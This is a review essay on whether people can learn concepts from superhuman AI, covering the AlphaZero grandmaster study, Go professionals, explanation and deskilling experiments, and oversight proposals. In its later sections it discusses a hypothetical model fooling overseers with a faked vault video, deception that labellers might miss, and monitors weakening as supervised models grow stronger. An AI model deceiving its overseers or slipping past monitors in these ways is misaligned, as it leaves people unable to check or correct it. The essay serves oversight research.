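The grandmasters may have improved without learning any particular concept. Every puzzle came from a position where the final version of AlphaZero chose a different move from a weaker version, so the natural-looking move was often wrong. After an hour of studying AlphaZero's answers, a player could have learned to distrust first impressions and look for slower, stranger moves, which would help with any of the puzzles.

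The preprint doesn't discuss this possibility, but the journal version acknowledges it and calls the study only a proof of concept. Schut and colleagues argue that top players are less susceptible because they already routinely search for moves that aren't obvious. That may be true, but these players had missed 39 of the first 52.

The grandmasters had no control condition, unlike the student networks, some of which trained on random positions. A simple control would have been to test each player on the other players' concepts as well as their own, before and after training. If the players had improved equally on both, they would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style.

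It is also unclear how many of the answers marked wrong were bad moves. The researchers didn't require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because that would have left mostly short tactical puzzles and few about strategy. In one drawn endgame, which Schut and colleagues list as a shortcoming, AlphaZero chose a rook move and the grandmaster preferred other moves that were also fine. In another puzzle, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster pointed out that many other moves also led to a draw but gave a human opponent the chance to go wrong. A player who learned to choose AlphaZero's move there would therefore win fewer games.

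In the final test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, and these answers counted as wrong. The scores therefore understate how often players noticed the move. Noticing it could mean they had partly learned the concept, but Schut and colleagues don't say how often players mentioned the move before training.

One of the failed concepts, playing for space and active pieces while a pawn behind, shows why noticing a move may not be enough. In the first set, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, though not every detail of the plan. In the final set, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black could reply by moving a rook to keep the extra pawn. AlphaZero's analysis included that reply but rated the rook as badly placed. The player had to recognise the plan and also evaluate the position several moves later to choose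 correctly.

For this reason, some of AlphaZero's choices may not be teachable. In one puzzle it kept the queens on the board in a position that looked dangerous, relying on a tactical defence deep in its calculations. The grandmaster said Black's attack would have worried them. For a person who can't calculate that far, the more cautious move may be better.

### What Go players learned from AI

Professional Go players have learned from AI on a much larger scale, without any explanation of the network's internals. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines to surround territory. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) recounts that one of AlphaGo's moves became famous because the program estimated that a human would play it only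 once in 10,000 times.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020. They used Leela Zero, an open-source program, to calculate how much each move cost the player:

gap = win probability after the program's move − win probability after the player's move

A player who finds a different move of equal value has a gap of zero, so this measure avoids the problem with the chess puzzles. It still depends on the program's evaluations, and some of the players had probably studied with Leela Zero itself.

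For a year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, professionals could study the moves it had played but could not query the program, and the average gap barely changed. In October 2017 Leela Zero became available, followed by similar programs and teaching tools. These show the win probability for any move and the moves the program predicts will follow. The gap then fell markedly over the first 50 moves, with no visible change between moves 51 and 140.

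Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the AI's "reasoning process" rather than from its actions alone. However, the programs showed the results of their searches, not the activations inside their networks. They could also analyse any position a player entered, including positions from their own games, whereas players could study only a limited number of AlphaGo's games. The improvement may have come from unlimited practice material as much as from the explanations. Players may also have needed a year or two to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

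Professionals who were doing military service when the programs came out, and had no access to them, showed no improvement. This comparison makes it less likely that all players were improving for some unrelated reason. But military service probably also left these players less time for any kind of practice.

### Was it memorisation?

The larger study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), covers more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It looked at the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play, as rated by another program, KataGo, changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

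Professionals could have achieved this by memorising the program's openings, so the researchers ran several checks. About 40% of players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other moves had also gone up. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had by then left every sequence in the database. Players also responded better when their opponents had just departed from the program's recommendations.

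These checks make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences. Players may still have memorised smaller patterns, because a corner of the board can look familiar even when the position as a whole is new. Still, professional games are close to the unaided test that the chess study tried to create, because players face new positions and can't consult a program.

Cheating can't explain most of the general improvement, because the improvement began before the pandemic moved matches online. Players do occasionally cheat, though. A 13-year-old professional admitted using AI in an online match in September 2020. Her average gap over the first 50 moves of that match was 1.02 percentage points, compared with 2.35 in her other games.

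In the 2023 study, players departed from earlier games sooner after superhuman AI appeared than before. The researchers compared the first new move in each game with all the other moves. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, the new moves were about 0.61 percentage points worse than the others before superhuman AI and about 0.09 points worse afterwards. New moves had become much less of a disadvantage, but they still weren't better than familiar ones. The study's title suggests that AI helped people by making them more original, but the researchers leave open whether novelty caused the improvement in play.

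The gains were also limited. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, Choi and others found that move quality rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. People remain far behind the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. At that difference, the best human would expect to win about one game in 1,600.

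### Changes in style, and learning from other players

A newer study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), examines professionals' style of play rather than its quality. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues calculated how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another, which they call strategic tension. When tension is high, one move can affect several parts of the board. They found that tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026, moving closer to the level in strong programs' play.

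Cerioli and colleagues interpret the rise in tension as learning from AI, but it began around 2008, and no program beat a top professional until 2016. They note that weaker programs were improving around that time. Players may have learned from those, or the early part of the trend may have another cause. More tension also doesn't mean better play, since among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Professionals still make more mistakes as the fighting builds up, while the programs seem not to. So professionals may have learned to leave positions unsettled, as the programs do, without learning to handle the consequences as well.

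Once some players have learned an idea from a program, others might learn it from them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that compared 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. People's moves matched the program's more often over the centuries, with a steep rise from 2017, possibly because people copy the program's solutions and keep using them.

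Game records alone can't confirm this, because they don't show whether a player learned a move from a program, a teacher or an opponent. The Korean players in military service had no access to the programs and didn't improve, although they could presumably see their colleagues' new moves in published games. This suggests that ideas don't pass easily from person to person. If so, watching people who have learned from an AI may teach professionals as little as watching AlphaGo did. The evidence is weak, however, because these players may have had little time to follow the game.

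### Did the grandmasters need AlphaZero's internals?

The grandmasters saw positions and AlphaZero's preferred lines, the same kind of output that Go players get from their programs. The study used AlphaZero's internals only to decide which positions to show together, so the grandmasters never saw a concept vector or an activation.

Sadler and Regan had already studied AlphaZero's games without this help in their 2019 book *Game Changer*, and picked out habits such as advancing pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues object that people who search for patterns by hand will mostly find ones close to what they already know. This is plausible, and it is the best argument for using the internals. A sparse vector can group positions that no teacher would have thought to put together, as it did with the bishop and the pawn.

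It is still unknown whether such a grouping helps people. The student networks learned more from grouped positions than from random ones, but a network can train on the same positions repeatedly. The grandmasters had four examples of each concept and about five minutes for each. If they couldn't see what the four had in common, the grouping would have made no difference to them.

A direct comparison would give two groups of players the same number of AlphaZero's puzzles, equally difficult and with the same lines to study. One group's puzzles would come from a few concept vectors and the other's from a random mixture. Both groups would take the same test on new puzzles from the taught concepts. Suppose half of the grandmasters' 22-point gain came from general familiarity with AlphaZero's style, so that the mixed group scored 36% and the concept group 47%. With 12 test puzzles per player, the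 experiment would need about 26 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the players varied much in strength. Since there aren't 52 players as strong as Kramnik and Gukesh, the experiment could recruit from the thousands of weaker masters, for whom AlphaZero's ideas would be just as new.

A third group could learn the way Go professionals do, by trying out moves and seeing how the program replies. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this to their method so that a player could find out why AlphaZero rejected a move. The grandmaster who worried about the rook could then have moved it and seen what AlphaZero did next.

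## Do people learn from explanations while an AI is helping them?

A grandmaster who explores a position with AlphaZero has set aside time to learn, but most overseers will see a model's explanations during ordinary work, next to an answer they have to accept or reject. Learning that happens as a by-product of another task is called incidental learning. If it happened reliably, overseers would get better at the job just by doing it with an AI, without needing a course.

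### When the answer is already on the screen

In the nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, people who saw a recommendation with a reason made better choices but learned no more than people who saw no explanation. In one of two further experiments, 268 people chose a meal first, then saw the AI's recommendation and reason, and could change their answer. In the other, 221 people saw only the reason, such as a fact about avocados, and had to work out which meal it favoured. Improvement is on the same scale as before, where 1 is a rise to a perfect score.

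| What the AI showed | Improvement with the AI | Later improvement, without the AI | Later improvement after practice without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and reason | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Recommendation and reason, after the person's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Reason only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Only people who saw the reason without a recommendation learned significantly more than they did without explanations. A replication with 270 volunteers gave the same result. While the AI was helping, people who saw only the reason also did at least as well as those who saw recommendations, so learning apparently didn't reduce their accuracy.

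That may not hold for harder tasks. The AI was always right, and anyone who had spotted the avocado could easily get the answer from its reason. An explanation of a subtle visual category would leave much more to work out, and people would make mistakes they could have avoided by copying a good model's answer. Gajos and Mamykina also didn't compare how long the designs took, though they expect deeper thinking to slow people down.

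They argue that people who already have an answer don't need to think about the explanation. They cite a navigation experiment in which people could see their position on a map. People found their way equally well with or without arrows telling them where to turn, but those without arrows learned more about the route and its surroundings.

The same could happen with images. In the reweighting model of perceptual learning, an AI's answer could serve as the label that adjusts the learner's weights. But this adjustment depends on the learner looking at the image. Someone who can copy the answer may barely glance at the image, in which case the label would change the weights little.

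This doesn't explain why people failed to learn when they had to answer first. In the same experiment, people also answered some questions without the AI, then saw "Correct" or "Not quite" with the same kind of explanation, and they improved by 0.35 on those facts. The main difference is that people who saw "Not quite" knew they were wrong, whereas people who saw the AI's recommendation knew only that a fallible program disagreed. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may also take explanations less seriously when they come from an AI. Either way, hiding the AI's answer until people have made their own choice may not be enough for them to learn.

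### Explaining the likely mistake

A contrastive explanation gives reasons why one option is better than a particular alternative. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether people learn more from such explanations when the alternative is the one they were likely to choose by mistake. They analysed data from 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Participants judged five characters alone, then 14 with help from a simulated AI, then five more alone. The AI was right about 10 of the 14.

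To generate the explanations, the researchers fitted the same scoring formula twice, once to an exercise scientist's choices and once to ordinary people's:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₇g₇

Each g measures how well an exercise suits the character in one respect, such as flexibility, and each w is the importance of that respect. The likely mistake is the exercise with the highest score under ordinary people's weights, leaving out the AI's own choice. The program then compares the two exercises using the expert's weights:

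difference in respect i = wᵢ · (gᵢ for the AI's choice − gᵢ for the likely mistake)

The explanation covers only the factors for which this difference isn't zero. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, while the AI recommends pilates. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is gentle and takes place indoors.

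| Help with the 14 characters | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Own answer first, then a recommendation contrasted with it | 57% | 43% |
| Recommendation contrasted with the likely mistake | 56% | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the likely mistake than from the ordinary explanation, with no significant loss of accuracy while the AI was helping. Seeing an answer therefore doesn't always prevent learning. But the gain was small, at eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. How much predicting the mistake matters is also unclear, because people who saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise scored lower afterwards, at 41%, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

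The comparison with people who had no AI is less trustworthy. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people and excluded those who seemed not to be trying, but they applied one of the exclusion rules, for near-random accuracy, only to people with AI help. The published statistics imply that 87 people remained in the group without AI and between 125 and 146 in each of the others. The groups may therefore have differed in ability or effort as well as in the help they received.

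The experiment also measured overreliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. People followed the wrong advice 58% of the time, whether they saw the ordinary explanation or the contrast with the likely mistake. Some of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway, because the researchers designed the AI to make mistakes that people were likely to make. But people with AI help got only 14% of these questions right, compared with 29% for people working alone. So explanations can improve people's unaided judgement even while the AI's advice makes them worse at avoiding its mistakes.

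In earlier research, people relied less on wrong advice if they had to answer first. In this study, they followed wrong advice 59% of the time even after giving their own answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation is more persuasive when it addresses the person's own answer, which is unhelpful when that answer was right. Participants' sense of competence did not correlate with how much they had learned, so a supervisor can't rely on people's own reports to find out who has learned.

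### Finding out whether the answer was right

Feedback that gives the correct answer after each case, called outcome feedback, might help people notice when an AI's explanations are misleading. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked for this effect in 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. Only 10 of the studies gave outcome feedback. The measure was how well people and AI did together compared with whichever did better alone:

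synergy = (score together − better of the two scores alone) / standard deviation

When people saw explanations but got no feedback on outcomes, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (synergy −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both explanations and feedback, synergy was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

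This fits the idea that explanations make an AI more persuasive, and that people need feedback to learn when to resist it. But the evidence is indirect. None of the studies compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, and only five of the publications that Berger and colleagues list combined feedback with explanations. Higher synergy also doesn't show that people got better at the task, because they may only have learned when to trust the AI.

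Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested these possibilities separately. They had 236 people estimate the prices of 20 houses while seeing an AI's prediction. One group saw no explanation. A second saw how much each feature mattered. A third saw a counterfactual, which described a similar house that the AI would value at €50,000 less. A fourth saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature instead of a single value. Everyone learned the true price after each house.

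For the next 20 houses, people estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction without seeing any prediction or explanation. Interval counterfactuals had helped people estimate prices while the AI was present, but without it, the four groups didn't differ significantly on either task.

The group without explanations was much like a labelled-examples control, because its members also learned the true prices. People may have learned from those prices, but there was no pre-test to measure this. With about 59 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the explanations. People who had seen interval counterfactuals were later more willing to let the AI estimate a price for them. That was often sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own, but these explanations increased reliance without a detectable increase in skill. The groups took similar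 amounts of time, between 24 and 25 minutes on average.

Other explanations have helped people reproduce an AI's answers. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, taught people how the factors behind one prediction, such as the risk of heart disease, differ from those behind a related one, such as the risk of diabetes. People understood the AI's second set of decisions better than with separate explanations, but it took more mental effort. The study tested how well people understood the AI, not whether they could judge the risks correctly without it.

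Outcome feedback is a problem for overseers, because they often have only the model's answer and may never find out the truth. The reweighting model gives a rough idea of what they lose. Suppose there are two categories, the model is right with probability p, and its mistakes are random. Each wrong label then cancels the effect of a right one, on average, so that:

learning speed = (2p − 1) × speed with correct labels

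If the model is 90% accurate, people learn at 80% of full speed, which is tolerable. But real models tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of cases, where their labels are consistently wrong. More practice on those cases would teach people the model's mistakes more thoroughly.

### Do people lose skills they already have?

People who work with an AI may also get worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

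In the three months before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

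There was no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else may explain the drop in unassisted detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. With the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than before it arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. AI raised detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials, so the lack of a rise here suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that those trials exaggerated the AI's benefit, because using it had made doctors worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison, but their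 data can't show which explanation is right.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found neither lost skill nor learning. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

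| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate after its removal was higher than their initial rate, but the difference disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change; 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each after the AI's removal, which raised the group's later rate because few of the colonoscopies it counted were theirs. By then the seven doctors had done an average of 93 colonoscopies each with an AI pointing out polyps, as well as many months of ordinary practice. The students in the lung X-ray experiment, who did learn, saw an outline only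 after they had searched the image themselves. This difference in timing may matter, although the students also had far more practice and always got correct outlines.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because they tested doctors after taking the AI away altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors became less focused, and cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less when an AI was looking for polyps. Inattention still harms patients, but regular work without the AI might correct it, while a doctor who could no longer recognise adenomas would need retraining.

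Long reliance on automation may do more lasting damage. Buçinca and colleagues describe a company whose accountants had used an automated system for years. The accountants' loss of skill became apparent only when the company stopped using the system.

Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some with access to GPT-4. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it later scored 17% lower without it than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. This was a randomised experiment, unlike the Polish study, so it is stronger evidence that having answers available can hinder learning.

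Withholding a model's answers at work could reduce accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time and an overseer working from its explanations is right 65% of the time, withholding the answer on every case would lower accuracy by 25 percentage points, and withholding it on one case in ten would lower it by 2.5 points. An employer could avoid this loss by using old cases with known outcomes for practice, though that would take up the overseer's time. The overseer would also find out which answers were wrong, which they might never learn from live work.

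## Why might overseers of superhuman models need to learn new distinctions?

Practice is worth the time only if overseers need the skill. A radiologist who can't see race in an X-ray may not need to learn how, because the hospital can use patients' records to check whether a diagnostic model makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. But a superhuman model may rely on something that nobody has thought to record. Some proposals for overseeing such models therefore depend on people acquiring part of the model's knowledge, while others try to let people check the model's work without that knowledge.

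### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, has suggested using a powerful model as a microscope. Hubinger (2019) describes the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warns that the account is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Developers would train a model only to make predictions, instead of building an agent that acts in the world. They would study the model's internals to find out what it had learned, and then decide for themselves what to do. Olah compares this with looking inside Google Translate to learn what the network knows about language, instead of just using it to get a translation.

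The retinal study was a small example of this, because Delavari and colleagues used their network to find differences that people could learn, not to sort patients.

Microscope AI would avoid some dangers, because nobody would have to deploy a system that acts by itself. The main objection is that agents are more useful. According to Hubinger, Olah thinks microscope AI is unlikely to compete with agents and expects more from other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before its release.

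The microscope might also become harder to use when people need it most. Olah thinks very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent concepts cleanly. In his view, concepts then become clearer as models improve. For example, he found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expects this trend to last until models reach roughly human level, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien". If this guess is right, concepts that only machines have would be well defined enough to teach, but people would have no familiar idea to start from.

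Olah also believes that, with enough effort, people could translate a whole network into readable code, perhaps as long as the code of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. A team could divide up the reading, but no single overseer would learn it all, so anyone judging a particular output would still need to find out which part of the code mattered for it.

### Imitative generalisation

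Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a proposal by Paul Christiano in which a computer searches directly for instructions that people can use. In Barnes's example, the task is to identify dog breeds that the available workers don't know. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the unlabelled photographs are on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or a photograph shows a husky if its bottom half is mostly white. A network trained in the usual way might learn the second rule and misidentify huskies on grass.

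People would find the first rule much more plausible, and the proposal makes use of this. The computer looks for the instructions, z, with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + log P(label₁ | photo₁, z) + log P(label₂ | photo₂, z) + …

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing the data. P(label | photo, z) is the probability that someone following the instructions would assign to the correct label.

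Suppose there are 100 labelled photographs, and people following either rule give the correct label a probability of 0.9 each time. In natural logarithms, the photographs add 100 × log 0.9, or −10.5, to each rule's score. If people give the wolf rule a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the snow rule 1 in 10,000, the totals are −15.1 and −19.7, so the wolf rule scores higher.

That result is fragile, though, because people can probably recognise a white background more reliably than a wolf-like dog. If this raised the probability under the snow rule to 0.95, the snow rule's total would be −14.3 and it would win. People's sense of what is plausible keeps them from accepting a bad rule only if that rule doesn't fit the data much better than a good one.

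Nobody could read every candidate, so networks would learn to imitate people's judgements and do most of the scoring. People would then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and another network would learn to copy their labels. This is easier for people than an unaided test because they can keep the instructions in front of them. But the instructions still have to work, and written descriptions often didn't help people classify rocks. Barnes accepts that describing a breed may be much harder than showing examples of it, and suggests adding diagrams. It is even less clear how anyone would write instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

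An alternative is to search for a network with notes attached, such as a note that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears. People could then run the network instead of following a very long text. The notes might be wrong, since a snow detector labelled "husky" would fit the first set of photographs perfectly. People could catch this error because they already know what dogs look like, and could notice the husky score going up without any sign of ears, tail or fur. With a concept that was new to them, they might not know which notes to doubt. Barnes calls imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

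### Adopting the model's picture of the world

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a model to report facts that its predictions depend on but don't reveal. They imagine a model that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that swapped the diamond for a convincing fake would also look good. The model's internal calculations would have to reflect the swap for it to predict the video correctly, but nobody watching the video could see the swap.

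Developers could train the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases simple enough for people to know the answer. But two kinds of answering system would do equally well in this training. One translates the model's internal calculations into an answer, and the other works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and people can't label those cases correctly.

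People could label these cases if they understood as much as the model. Christiano and colleagues consider having people adopt the model's picture of the world. They represent a person's picture as a Bayes net, which is a set of variables, such as the diamond's location, linked by probabilities. A method called imitative generalisation would search for the changes to this net that most improved the person's predictions. Someone with the improved net might understand a weakness in the camera's transistors that no human had known about, and could then recognise plans that exploited it.

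Christiano and colleagues object that the best net for predicting the video may have no variable for the diamond. If the net represented what was at each point in the room, people could still find the diamond by checking every point. But if it represented only atoms, or things with no familiar description, people might be able to predict every frame of the video and still not know whether the diamond was there. They call this an ontology mismatch, and it would leave overseers unable to apply the model's predictive skill to what they care about.

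The objection shows only that the strategy could fail. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject any strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure. They also think people who had the model's net might work out how it corresponds to familiar objects, perhaps within a few years, but they can't specify how people would know they had found the right correspondence. In the medical studies, patients' records supplied the correspondence by connecting each new feature to sex or survival.

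The vault example also supports the view that overseers don't need new distinctions. If the model honestly answered whether the diamond would still be in the room, people could reject any plan that got a "no" without understanding how the theft worked. They would need only the ordinary idea of a diamond being in a room.

### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models need new shared words because familiar ones hide the differences between human and machine concepts. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call this property sentiment-M (M for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.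 A similar reminder might have helped the people who decided that a feature stood for "branches" and then had trouble applying that label.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a longer description in existing words might do instead of a new word, but think it would be as awkward as having to describe a house every time one mentioned it. Against the objection that models' concepts will converge with people's as models improve, they argue that superhuman models will, by definition, be able to do things that people don't know how to do. This is a good reason to expect unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't show that a new word would help anyone learn them, and they acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

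The researchers add a word to a language model by freezing the model and adjusting only the numbers that represent the new word, until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of response. In one experiment, they had Google's model Gemma rate its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the best and worst. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for ones that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for ones that were "extremely not good". It refused a request for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, which is informative because refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest.

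Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple properties, such as brevity and flattery, and asked the model what each word meant. They then put the model's description into the prompt in place of the word and measured the effect:

share of gap closed = (new score − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

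The words closed 92% of the gap on average, and the descriptions closed 83%. The descriptions therefore work on a model, but people might not learn much from them. Gemma suggested "lack" as one synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Requesting "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which nobody would guess from the English word. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the description called for random words, misspellings and broken sentences. It closed 127% of the gap, but a reader would expect gibberish rather than incorrect answers.

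Ordinary words may be enough for ideas that people already have. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that a new word for short answers worked about as well as a plain instruction, closing 95.5% of the gap compared with 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the plain instruction did better (86% compared with 69%). New words seem more useful for a property that is harder to describe. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for responses to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

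These experiments measured how models behave, not what people learn. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that a language model could teach its concepts in conversation, adapting the lesson to what the person already understands. A chess tutor of this kind could name one of AlphaZero's ideas, set puzzles on it and answer questions, whereas the grandmasters had only puzzles and AlphaZero's lines to learn from. This is still a proposal, and Kim and colleagues think it is less suitable for high-stakes work with models that might deceive people.

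### Checking answers without learning the distinction

People can often check things they couldn't do themselves. The clearest case is a machine-checked proof, where a computer verifies each step and nobody has to follow the reasoning, even if it is far beyond human ability. People only have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, a proof that a vault's door will stay shut doesn't show that the vault is secure if a thief can come through the ceiling. But many things that overseers care about, such as whether a scan looks cancerous, have no formal statement to prove.

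Debate is less strict but applies more widely. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge decides who is right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a version in which one AI proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker AI judges it. In one pairing, the judge could solve 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, and the debating model 62.5%. Adding the critic raised judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but made no difference in the other two. Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

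These tasks involved code and logic, where a critic can produce something the judge can check, such as an input that makes a program fail. With a picture, a critic can only point to what it sees, so if the critic argues that the ring around an optic disc is unusually dark, the judge has to be able to see that it is.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had human judges choose between two statements about a little-known technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards, but didn't improve with a single AI adviser, who might be arguing for either answer. However, the researchers had deliberately given about half the judges a false belief about the topic beforehand. The percentages also imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Other judges answered a related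 question that their debate hadn't covered. Their accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance, so there is little sign that debate taught people anything they could use on new questions.

Overseers could also let an AI monitor do the judging. In the same study, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before reading the debates and 90% afterwards, although comparing it with people isn't quite fair because it had no false beliefs to overcome. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. Monitors also have to improve as the models they oversee do. Elasky and colleagues cite research by Engels and others on four oversight games, including one about hidden flaws in code, in which oversight succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

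Another option is to split a task into parts that people can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses this for tasks too fuzzy to supervise directly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating parts of a task helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The parts showed what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

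### Judgements that people still have to make

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal versions of debate that need only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim, though those few may be the hard ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so people have to verify the AI's output. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), supervising each step of a model's reasoning works best when every step has a checkable answer, as in mathematics. Open-ended work by agents often lacks such answers, so the survey concludes that it is too early to rank this method against others for such work.

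In the deception experiment, somebody had to decide what counts as suspicious. People must also decide this for an AI monitor, usually by labelling examples. If a superhuman model deceived people in a new way, the labellers would have to recognise it, or the monitor might learn to ignore it.

People may be able to decide whether a concept matters without being able to see it themselves. For example, people can use records to find that a diagnostic model's answers depend on patients' race. They must then decide whether this is a harmful bias or reflects a real difference in disease, which takes medical and moral knowledge but not the ability to recognize race in X-rays.

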